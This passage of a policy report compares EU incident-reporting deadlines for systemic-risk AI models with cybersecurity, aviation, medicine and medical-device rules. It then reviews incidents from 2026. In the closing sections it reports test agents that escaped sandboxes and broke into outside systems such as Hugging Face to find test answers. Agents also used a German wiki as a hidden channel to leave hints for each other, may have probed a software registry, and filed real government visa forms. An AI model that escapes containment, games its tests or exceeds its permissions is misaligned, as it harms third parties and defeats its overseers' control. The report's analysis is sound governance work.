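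In December 2024, the Irish regulator also fined Meta EUR 8 million for leaving out information that it could and should have included in its notification of a 2018 Facebook breach. The fine was part of a EUR 251 million total, most of it for weaknesses in the service's design. A company that already has the facts therefore gains little by meeting the deadline with an almost empty report.

The Twitter decision is the most relevant to the Code because the Code doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the signatory's, and many signatories have an American parent and a European subsidiary. The decision interprets a different law and doesn't bind the AI Office, but it shows that a European regulator may refuse to let a company benefit from slow communication within its own group.

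There is much less evidence on the newer laws. Under NIS2, each country sends ENISA anonymised figures every three months, and ENISA shares its findings mainly with other authorities, every six months. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines have applied to manufacturers for only three months, which is too short to judge how many reports are late or contain too little information.

### Which laws bind a model provider

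The GDPR almost always applies to a provider that offers a chatbot to people in the EU. The provider is normally the controller for consumers' accounts and conversations. When a business uses the model to handle its own customers' data, the business is usually the controller and the provider is its processor. The provider must then tell the business about a breach without undue delay, and the business notifies the authority.

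A controller with a main office in the EU can usually notify a single lead authority. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidance, a company without an EU office must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live. A Chinese or American developer without an EU office could therefore have to notify up to 27 authorities of one breach.

NIS2 doesn't list AI models among the services it covers, but it lists cloud computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell. Companies that sell only access to their own models are harder to classify. They could argue that customers buy answers rather than computing resources. A regulator could reply that the directive's preamble counts software delivered over the internet as a cloud service. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but companies can't be sure until regulators or courts decide.

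The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 defines a significant incident more precisely for cloud providers. The definition covers any incident that has led, or could lead, to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets, which would very probably include secret model weights. A cloud provider would therefore have to report the theft of such weights within 24 hours, even if no service failed and nobody had used them. Under the Code, however, it is unclear whether a theft without further harm must be reported.

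The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as desktop and phone apps, including the remote servers that the manufacturer designed and the app needs to work. It generally does not cover a model that customers can reach only through a website or an API. Most large providers have at least one app, so they have to check whether an incident affects that app's security.

DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report incidents to financial supervisors, but not the model providers that supply them. If a bank's fraud checks stop working because its model provider is under attack, the bank files the report, and its contract must require the provider to help. The provider may therefore have to answer a bank's questions within hours, even though DORA sets no deadline for the provider itself.

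### One theft and its reports

Suppose Halvorn, the invented provider from the specimen report, has its main EU office in Belgium and sells both cloud access to its model and a desktop chatbot. An intruder copies the model's weights and a database with the names, email addresses and conversations of 40,000 consumers. Halvorn's security team confirms both thefts at 9 a.m. on Monday 12 April 2027.

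The calendar below assumes that NIS2 covers Halvorn as a cloud provider, that the theft affects the security of the desktop app, and that the Code's five-day deadline applies to a theft that causes no further harm. It also assumes that Halvorn files each report at its deadline and resolves the incident on 1 June.

| Due in 2027 | Report | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 13 April, 9 a.m. | NIS2 early warning | Belgian CSIRT or other national authority |
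| Tuesday 13 April, 9 a.m. | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | Belgian CSIRT and ENISA |
| Thursday 15 April, 9 a.m. | NIS2 incident notification | Belgian CSIRT or other national authority |
| Thursday 15 April, 9 a.m. | Cyber Resilience Act incident notification | Belgian CSIRT and ENISA |
| Thursday 15 April, 9 a.m. | GDPR notification | Belgian data-protection authority |
| Without undue delay | Message to the affected consumers | The 40,000 people |
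| Saturday 17 April | Initial report under the Code | AI Office |
| Saturday 15 May | NIS2 final report | Belgian CSIRT or other national authority |
| Saturday 15 May | Cyber Resilience Act final report | Belgian CSIRT and ENISA |
| Saturday 15 May | First intermediate report under the Code | AI Office |
| Saturday 31 July | Final report under the Code | AI Office |

Under the GDPR, a company must inform the people affected by a data breach when the risk to them is high, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. Halvorn has to tell the consumers because private conversations with a chatbot could expose illnesses, debts or affairs.

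Halvorn must send official bodies six reports in the first five days. By Saturday it has described the attack and assessed its severity for the other authorities, so the report under the Code needs fairly little extra work. It mainly has to add which version of the model the intruder took, what the intruder could do with it, and whether the company recommends any action by the authorities.

The AI Office is also notified last, four days after the CSIRT, although the stolen weights may pose the largest risk. The other recipients have no general duty to inform it immediately. If NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act did not apply, Halvorn would only have to submit the GDPR notification on Thursday, send the message to consumers and file the reports under the Code. In that case, if the thief had taken the weights but no personal data, the Code's report could be the only one.

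### The single entry point and the 96-hour deadline

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies send reports through a single entry point run by ENISA. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the entry point would cover reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the rules on electronic identification and the directive on critical entities.

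The other change would extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. Halvorn's GDPR notification would then be due on Friday morning, one day before its report under the Code. Most misdirected letters would no longer require notification.

Member states accepted the longer deadline but rejected the EU-wide entry point. Agence Europe's *trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that several governments considered the entry point too complex and feared it would put information systems and national security at risk. A single store of reports about unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies.

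The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Each country would instead set up its own entry point, supported by an EU-level information point (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Under the June compromise text, the information point would only direct companies to the right place and could not receive or store reports (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

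The June text would also remove one of Halvorn's duplicate reports, because a manufacturer's report on a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act would count as its NIS2 report if it contained the information NIS2 requires. It would give countries 30 months from the law's entry into force before companies had to use the national entry points.

In May 2026, BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that the national approach would replace one EU channel with "fragmented and overlapping" ones. The criticism is fair for a company that has to report in several countries, but a company like Halvorn, which reports mostly in one, would still make fewer separate submissions than it does now.

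None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) still said that negotiations could begin only once the Parliament had a position.

Neither change covers reports under the Code. The longer deadline applies only to personal data breaches, and neither the Commission nor the member states included Article 55 of the AI Act among the duties companies could fulfil through an entry point. A national entry point would also suit these reports poorly, because their main recipient is an EU body. In *EU* (2025), BSA asked the Commission to avoid duplicate reporting under AI and cybersecurity laws, but Halvorn would still have to write to the AI Office separately.

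### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with cybersecurity law works best for stolen model weights. The theft happens on the provider's own servers, where its security staff can examine the logs, and they would be investigating anyway. A company that can describe a theft to a CSIRT within 72 hours can also describe it to the AI Office, so the Code's five days are generous in this case.

It works less well when a model attacks someone else or harms a person through its advice. The victim often sees the damage first, and the provider may have only a record of an ordinary-looking conversation. Booking.com was in a similar position because the criminals deceived hotel staff, but a hotel alerted the company. The victim of an AI-assisted attack may not know which company's model the attackers used.

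The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities is a closer match for these cases. The attack happens in a customer's system, the manufacturer often hears of it from outside, and the deadline for its final report depends on when it has a fix. But engineers can usually test a suspected software flaw by repeating the attack, while a model may respond differently to the same request each time, so a provider may need many trials to learn why it caused harm. A fixed one-month limit for finding the root cause would therefore suit many software flaws better than it would suit models.

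The shorter deadlines for first reports transfer more easily, because the Code's deadlines run only from when a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. The bigger difficulty is how long the provider may take to learn this. The GDPR's rule for processors may help more with that than its 72-hour deadline, because it requires the company that discovers a breach to tell the company that must report it. The Code binds only signatories, so it can't impose the same duty on a business that builds a product on someone else's model. A provider could put that duty in its contracts with such businesses, but those contracts would not bind a victim who has never dealt with the provider.

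## How aviation, medicines and medical devices stage their reports

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and medical devices collected staged reports for decades before the Code existed. Their systems deal mainly with injuries and deaths, so they are a better guide than cybersecurity law to the Code's 10-day and 15-day deadlines. They also provide much more evidence on how often reports arrive late or not at all.

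| Rules | First report | Later reports | Who investigates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation safety problems (Regulation 376/2014) | 72 hours for the person who notices, then 72 hours for the employer | Preliminary analysis within 30 days, final results normally within three months | The company, while the authority monitors |
| Aviation accidents and close calls (Regulation 996/2010, ICAO Annex 13) | Without delay | Preliminary report within 30 days, final report within 12 months if possible | An independent state authority |
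| Medicines on the market (Directive 2001/83) | 15 days for serious suspected side effects, 90 days for others | New information, within the same limits | The company and medicines regulators |
| Medicines in clinical trials (Regulation 536/2014) | 7 days for unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening, 15 days for other unexpected serious ones | Missing facts in the 7-day cases within 8 more days | The trial's sponsor and medicines regulators |
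| Medical devices (Regulation 2017/745) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Follow-up reports, then a final report with no fixed deadline | The manufacturer, while the authority monitors |
| Systemic-risk models (the Code) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks, then a final report 60 days after resolution | The provider |

### Aviation's two tracks

EU aviation law handles everyday safety problems separately from accidents. For everyday problems, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* covers any event that endangers an aircraft, or could if nobody corrects it. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other staff have 72 hours to report an event that may pose a significant risk, "unless exceptional circumstances prevent this". Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority.

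Suppose a mechanic finds a cracked engine mount on 1 March 2027 and tells the airline on 4 March. The airline must notify the authority by 7 March. If its analysis points to a safety risk, it reports any preliminary results and planned repairs by 3 April. The final results are due by 4 June "in principle", which gives the airline some leeway in a difficult case.

Staff have their own legal deadline, so a mechanic who waited two weeks to report would personally break the law. This discourages delays that are still possible under the Code, such as when a support desk is slow to pass on complaints.

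Aviation law also counts the deadline for final results from the first notification, whether or not the company has found a fix. In the earlier example of the parcel company, such a deadline would fall around 1 June. Under the Code, it would fall on 9 July, or on 8 October if the new safeguard failed its tests.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires crew, operators, manufacturers and others involved in an accident or "serious incident" to notify a state investigation authority without delay. In aviation, a serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, such as two airliners missing each other by a few metres on a runway. The authority must investigate even if nobody was hurt, whereas the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

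Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the global standards of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, sets the later stages. The investigating state sends a preliminary report within 30 days and publishes a final report within 12 months if possible. If it needs longer, it publishes an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

A recent American case shows why investigators need both stages. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. About a month later, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that four bolts had been missing. The board needed until June 2025 to establish why the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without them. An AI provider might likewise discover within weeks that a safeguard was switched off, but need much longer to explain why nobody had noticed.

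### When the clock starts for medicines

Under Directive 2001/83, companies must report serious suspected side effects of their medicines within 15 days and other suspected side effects within 90 days. The reports go to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency runs.

The agency's guidance on when these periods start is far more precise than the Code's reference to awareness. Each period starts when anyone at the company has information on an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If a doctor tells a sales representative on Friday about a patient with liver failure, the 15 days run from Friday, even if the company's safety department hears of the case only on Wednesday.

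A similar test for AI might require an identifiable victim, source, model and harm. The drawback is the number of messages a provider would have to check. Drug companies train their staff to pass on any mention of a side effect, but the provider of a popular chatbot hears from far more people, few of whom describe an injury as clearly as a doctor would.

Clinical trials have shorter deadlines, probably because other participants are still taking the drug. Under Regulation 536/2014, the sponsor has 7 days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. If the first report is incomplete, the sponsor has 8 more days to complete it.

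The trial rules also cover harm that gets worse. If a patient seems to be recovering from a reaction and then dies, the sponsor has 7 days from learning of the death. The Code has no such rule. In the earlier ransomware example, a similar rule would give the provider two days from when the hospital discovered that its backups were unusable, instead of a deadline that had already passed.

### The device rules behind the Code's numbers

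Article 87 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, like the Code, but for different events.

| Window | Medical devices | Systemic-risk models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | None | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 days | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | Death |
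| 15 days | Other serious incidents | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights |
| Start of the window | Awareness of the incident or threat | Awareness of the model's involvement |

The difference matters most when the victim survives. If a faulty insulin pump delivers an overdose that puts a patient in a coma, the manufacturer has at most 10 days to report it, whereas a chatbot's provider has 15 days if the chatbot recommended the same overdose with the same result.

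The two-day windows have even less in common. The device rules define a serious public health threat as an event that could create an imminent risk of death or serious illness and may require prompt action. A manufacturer that discovers a batch of contaminated heart valves could therefore have to report within two days, before any patient falls ill. The Code's two-day window requires irreversible damage that has already occurred. If the two-day limit came from the device rules, lawmakers kept the number but no longer let risk alone trigger it.

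Article 87 also states that the reporting period should take account of the incident's severity. If the Code's 10-day and 15-day deadlines come from the device rules, severity would explain why they differ.

Under the device rules, an incident is serious if it led, "might have led" or might lead to a death or a serious deterioration in health. A device manufacturer therefore has to report some near misses that a model provider does not have to report.

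The Code is stricter than the medical device regulation about the later stages. A device manufacturer may send an incomplete initial report if necessary to meet the deadline. It then sends follow-up reports as it learns more, and a final report with its conclusions and any corrective action. The regulation sets no number of days for follow-up or final reports, but the EU's standard form has a box for each stage and a field for the expected date of the next report. That field would be a useful addition to the Commission's template for AI incidents.

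In December 2025, the Commission proposed extending the 15-day limit for medical devices to 30 days for what Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) calls "non-critical" serious incidents. The extension would not cover public health threats, deaths or serious deterioration in health, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission proposes reform of the Medical Devices Regulation*. The proposal was still before the Parliament and the Council in May 2026, when a position paper from the trade association MedTech Europe, *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), supported the Commission's aim of streamlining the rules.

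After the change, the deadlines would no longer match, but that would be little reason to give AI companies 30 days. The Code's 15-day deadline for health covers serious harm that has already happened, and the proposal appears to exclude such harm from the longer period. The extra time would mostly help manufacturers whose devices nearly caused serious harm.

### Suspicion, common terms and pooled reports

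Companies in all three sectors have to report before they have proof. A device manufacturer must report once a causal link between the device and the incident is "reasonably possible". If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it within the usual deadline. A similar rule in the Code would have given OpenAI a clear basis for its report on the German wiki.

Device regulators also have a procedure for disagreements about seriousness. When a patient or doctor reports a suspected serious incident, the regulator makes sure the manufacturer hears about it. If the manufacturer thinks the incident wasn't serious, it has to explain why, and the regulator can reject the explanation and demand a full report. The AI Office can ask a provider for information about an event, but the Code doesn't set up a routine procedure like this one.

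Reports are easier to compare when everyone uses the same terms. If three hospitals describe the same pump fault as "ran fast", "gave too much" and "overdelivered", a computer may count three different faults. The standard form for medical devices uses codes for the fault, the injury and the findings of the investigation. Drug companies describe side effects with terms from a shared medical dictionary. Aviation databases use an international classification and a common scale of risk, and the rules discourage the answer "unknown".

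The Code asks for descriptions and sets no comparable codes, partly because the field is young. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Even a short list of codes could help, for example with separate codes for an agent that exceeded its permissions and a filter that failed to block a harmful answer.

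Common terms let analysts find patterns across many companies. European aviation authorities send their reports to a central database within 30 days of entering them in their national one, and analysts from across the EU examine them together. Device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could make a device's risks unacceptable. One skin rash from a glucose monitor may not indicate a defect, but a sudden rise from 10 a month to 200 could be due to a bad batch of glue.

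The AI Office already receives all the reports under the Code, so it doesn't need to merge national databases. It will probably have little data for a statistical test, because there are few providers and serious incidents are rare. Near misses would supply more cases, but signatories seldom have to report them.

### Protection for people who report

Aviation law protects the people who report as well as the information they provide. It relies on "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes in keeping with their experience and training. An employer may not penalise a mechanic for reporting that he had fitted the wrong part. Subject to their criminal law, EU countries also refrain from bringing proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from such a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of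 an obvious risk.

The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing applies to the company, so it offers little to an engineer who realises she mistakenly gave a test agent internet access. She might be the only person who could explain the incident within five days, and she has a reason to keep quiet. The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets her report her employer, but it isn't designed for telling her employer about her own error. A company could solve this by adopting internal rules like those aviation law requires.

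Another question is whether the body that receives reports should also be able to punish the company. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and concluded that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable. The two aims often require opposite designs, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. Wei and Heim suggest governments may need a separate system for each.

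The AI Office has to learn from the same companies it supervises. Medical device regulators do too, and they still receive large numbers of reports, so combining the two roles can work when reporting is mandatory. The combination is less suited to near misses, which companies mostly report by choice.

### Late and missing reports

The best evidence on late reports comes from the United States, where device manufacturers have 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022. These reports covered 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions, according to Physician's Weekly (2025).

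HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) states that 9.1% of reports arrived after more than 180 days. Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025) explains that the nearly 30% of reports often described as late include some with missing or invalid dates. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* therefore overstates the finding when it says that about 3 in 10 reports missed the 30-day deadline, because some of the reports with missing or invalid dates may have arrived on time.

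Without the missing dates, a regulator can't tell when the reporting period began and so can't enforce the deadline. The AI Office could avoid the same problem by adding a field for the date of awareness to its template.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late medical device reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. A regulator could therefore make a large difference by concentrating on a few companies. This concentration also suggests that most manufacturers can meet a fixed deadline, although theirs is twice as long as the longest one in the Code.

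Many harmful events never reach a manufacturer or regulator. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different groups of studies with widely varying results, so they cannot be combined into an exact reporting rate. For medicines, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported.

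Reporting can be much more complete in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves visible traces, and several groups of people may notice and report it, whereas a doctor may mistake a medicine's side effect for a symptom of the patient's illness.

Harm from a chatbot's advice is more like a medicine's side effect than a bird strike, because its cause can be harder to identify. A patient who took the wrong dose may not tell the hospital where the advice came from, and the hospital may not think to contact the chatbot's provider. The reporting period would then not start, so shortening it would not help.

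An editorial on the late device reports, quoted in the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), also pointed out the limits of waiting for people to report problems. It called for regulators to look for them in data from routine health care. An AI provider could similarly search users' conversations with its models for signs of serious harm, subject to privacy law. This would probably uncover more incidents than shortening the deadline would.

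### Evidence and independent investigators

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that evidence survives a crash, and EU law requires the people involved to preserve recordings afterwards. Evidence can still be lost, as when the voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines jet recorded over the sounds of the blowout because nobody stopped it in time.

Device manufacturers can learn a lot from examining a returned device, but they often can't, for example because an implant is still inside the patient. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of 5.1 million US reports from 2015 to 2019.

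An AI provider has one advantage over both, because it can save a copy of the model and run it thousands of times, but the copy is of limited use without the messages and tool results that the model received at the time. The Code does not appear to set a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs before anyone knows about an incident. As in the aviation rule, the provider could stop all routine deletion of relevant logs as soon as it suspects that its model was involved.

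The other major difference is that the investigators who look for the cause of an air accident take no instructions from the airline, the manufacturer or the aviation regulator. The EU's aviation safety agency can examine the wreckage and advise the investigators, but it is not allowed to take part in determining the causes. The investigators aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame.

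The EU strengthened this independence in 2010 because some smaller investigation authorities depended on regulators for money, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2019). Commercial aviation deaths in Europe fell from an average of 114 a year in 2005–2010 to 46 a year in 2011–2016. Aircraft, training and other safety rules also changed, and a single large crash can alter the average, so the fall does not show that the reform saved lives.

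Under the Code, a provider investigates its own model and decides when the incident is resolved. The device rules are the closer comparison, because manufacturers also investigate their own products. But a device regulator must monitor the manufacturer's investigation, and it can intervene or open an independent one. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to check the provider's findings after every serious incident.

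The time limits reflect this difference. Sixty days after resolution is a reasonable deadline for a company's own account. If an incident takes a month to resolve, the company has about three months in total, close to what aviation allows for a company's final results. Sixty days would be very short for an outside team that had to learn how an unfamiliar model works. Air accident investigators have about a year and can take longer. They also publish their findings so that every airline can learn from one airline's accident, whereas reports under the Code are confidential.

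Asking the AI Office to investigate would only partly solve the problem of independence. The office supervises the providers, so its own decisions could contribute to an incident. In the Alaska Airlines case, the National Transportation Safety Board found that weak oversight by the aviation regulator had contributed to the accident. If the AI Office had accepted a provider's assurances about a safeguard that later failed, someone outside the office would need to examine that decision.

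## The incidents of 2026 and what the AI Office was told

The deadlines were first tried in practice in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted outside the limits of their tests. In the worst cases, the agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most of what outsiders know about the resulting reports to the AI Office comes from short remarks by Commission officials.

| Case | Event | Provider's awareness | Notice to the Commission | Publication |
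| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 9 July | Between 16 and 20 July | By 23 July, and probably before 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | During a review that began on 23 July | Before publication | 30 July by Anthropic |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | Some weeks before 4 September | Sources conflict | 4 September by outside researchers |
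| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Not public | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September by outside researchers |
| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Not public | No report known | October by Anthropic |

In the three cases where the date of awareness is roughly known, the provider took more than five days to recognise its model's involvement. The Code allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

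### Hugging Face

The attack began on 9 July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its August technical report, and announced this on 21 July.

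On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He gave no date for it. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents "before they become public", The Indian Express reported. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, so in OpenAI's case the officials presumably meant before the company itself announced it.

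Whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline depends on when it became aware and when it told the Commission:

| OpenAI became aware on | Report due by | Notice before the announcement of 21 July | Notice on 23 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | 21 July | On time | Two days late |
| 18 July | 23 July | On time | On time |
| 20 July | 25 July | On time | On time |

OpenAI therefore probably met the deadline. If the officials' account is right, it did so even counting from the day of Hugging Face's disclosure.

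This conclusion relies on OpenAI's own account of what it knew. According to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI has said that it became aware only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. If someone responsible for handling incidents at OpenAI had recognised the escape that weekend, the report would have been due on 16 or 17 July, and a notice sent just before the announcement would have been late.

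The notification also had to contain enough to count as an initial report. Regnier would not discuss its contents. The officials said on 31 July that both companies would send more information, which is consistent with the Code's staged reporting. If OpenAI filed an initial report on 21 July and the incident was still unresolved four weeks later, its first intermediate report was due by 18 August. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said whether one was submitted.

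Finally, the five-day window has to cover the attack. It clearly does on the wider reading, since a model carried out a serious cyberattack. The narrower reading also requires the attack to have caused one of the Act's four harms. Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customer-facing models and datasets on the platform, which makes serious damage to property harder to show. A leak of personal data would be a stronger ground. HSF Kramer explains that European data-protection law applies even without a human attacker, so Hugging Face may have had its own 72-hour deadline to notify a data-protection authority.

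### Anthropic's three breaches

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began a review on 23 July and went through more than 140,000 test runs, Hardwareluxx reports. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security.

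Anthropic told the Commission before publishing its findings on 30 July. Neither the date of discovery nor the date of the notice is public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met the five-day deadline. If its reviewers recognised the first breach on 25 July or later, any notice by 30 July was on time. If they recognised it on the first day of the review, the report was due on 28 July, and a notice sent just before publication would have been late. Anthropic could probably have covered all three breaches in one report, because they had similar causes.

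The three months between the April breach and the review did not count toward Anthropic's reporting deadline under Measure 9.3, because the company did not yet know what its model had done. The evidence was already in its records of past tests, and staff found the breaches within a week once they searched those records. An earlier search could have started the reporting period in April or May, but the Code's monitoring rules, which start at a model's release, would not have required one.

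Both companies told the Commission before its power to enforce the reporting duty began on 2 August. Fear of an immediate penalty therefore cannot explain why they did so, though they knew the AI Office would soon have new powers.

### The German wiki

Outsiders exposed the next two cases. On 4 September, four security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for software developers as a bulletin board, which CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described as a hijacking. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, gives the researchers' count as 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. TNW's figure is somewhat higher, at about 18,000 posts. The agents stored results, exchanged answers and left hints for later agents.

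OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Insider.gr's *OpenAI* relays a Reuters report that the company's executives had learned of it weeks earlier but kept it secret while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. That might explain the company's public silence, but not a failure to tell the AI Office in confidence.

News reports differ on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the hijacked German wiki. Reuters, in a 7 September story carried by CNA, reported that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had sent an incident report about it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki incident.

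Both versions appear to come from the same Commission briefing on 7 September. ABC Color quotes Regnier confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but the quotation does not name the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports his words similarly. The clearest support for Reuters comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *Після інцидентів із ШІ-агентами OpenAI в Єврокомісії уважно стежать за ситуацією*, which reports that a journalist asked how the Commission had reacted to the wiki incident and Regnier replied that "in this case" it had received a report.

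Regnier could still have been referring to the notification about Hugging Face, which the Commission had received in July, and that would reconcile the two versions. Euractiv was also in contact with the Commission again before publishing, although the answer it quotes concerns a different incident. The Reuters version seems slightly better supported because of the question Regnier was answering, but the conflict remains unresolved. The other outlets that reported a filing add little evidence because they were covering the same briefing.

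If OpenAI sent a report, the date is unknown. If the company's executives learned of the wiki on 14 August, three weeks before the researchers published, a report would have been due on 19 August under the five-day window or 29 August under the 15-day window. A report sent in response to the press coverage would have missed both deadlines.

It is also doubtful that either window applied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. The AI Office could still treat the agents' attempts to exploit flaws in the site as a cyberattack if they were serious enough.

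### RubyGems and the visa forms

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws.

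A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. Euractiv infers from this that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The dispute over the RubyGems incident is mainly about what the agents did, and the AI Office could ask OpenAI for its logs. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw and failed, this was a near miss, which has no reporting deadline, so OpenAI could leave it unreported without relying on a narrow interpretation. If they succeeded and caused serious damage, OpenAI could not wait to report it until it had confirmed the researchers' account.

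Anthropic disclosed a similar event in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported this to the US government along with other unintended actions by its models. It has not said publicly whether it also told the AI Office, and no reporting deadline clearly required it to.

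*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents attacked, and government evaluators. It takes this as a sign of important gaps, because several jurisdictions already require reports. The EU's system could in principle be working without the public seeing it, but the Commission's answer on RubyGems shows that at least one incident reached the AI Office without a formal report.

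### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a framework for disclosing misalignment, the term AI developers use when a model acts in ways they did not intend. According to Insider.gr, it said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting such incidents in training, testing and use. This is true of misalignment that causes no harm, but OpenAI had already accepted a standard for reporting serious incidents by signing the Code.

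The framework appeared on 16 September. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework to speed up incident reporting, and says that OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same announcement. Euractiv mentions neither deadlines nor a threshold for misalignment without damage. Before the framework came out, TNW had singled out that threshold as the point to watch.

A company's own framework can cover events that the Code leaves out, such as the wiki and the visa forms. Its weakness is that the company decides which events qualify, whom to tell and whether to change the rules later. The AI Office could not enforce the framework as it stands, but could use it as evidence. For example, a company that promised to publish a case of misalignment within a week would struggle to argue that it needed longer to send the AI Office a confidential report on a more serious case.

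Little had changed by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide what, when and how to report after such incidents, although governments were demanding change.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

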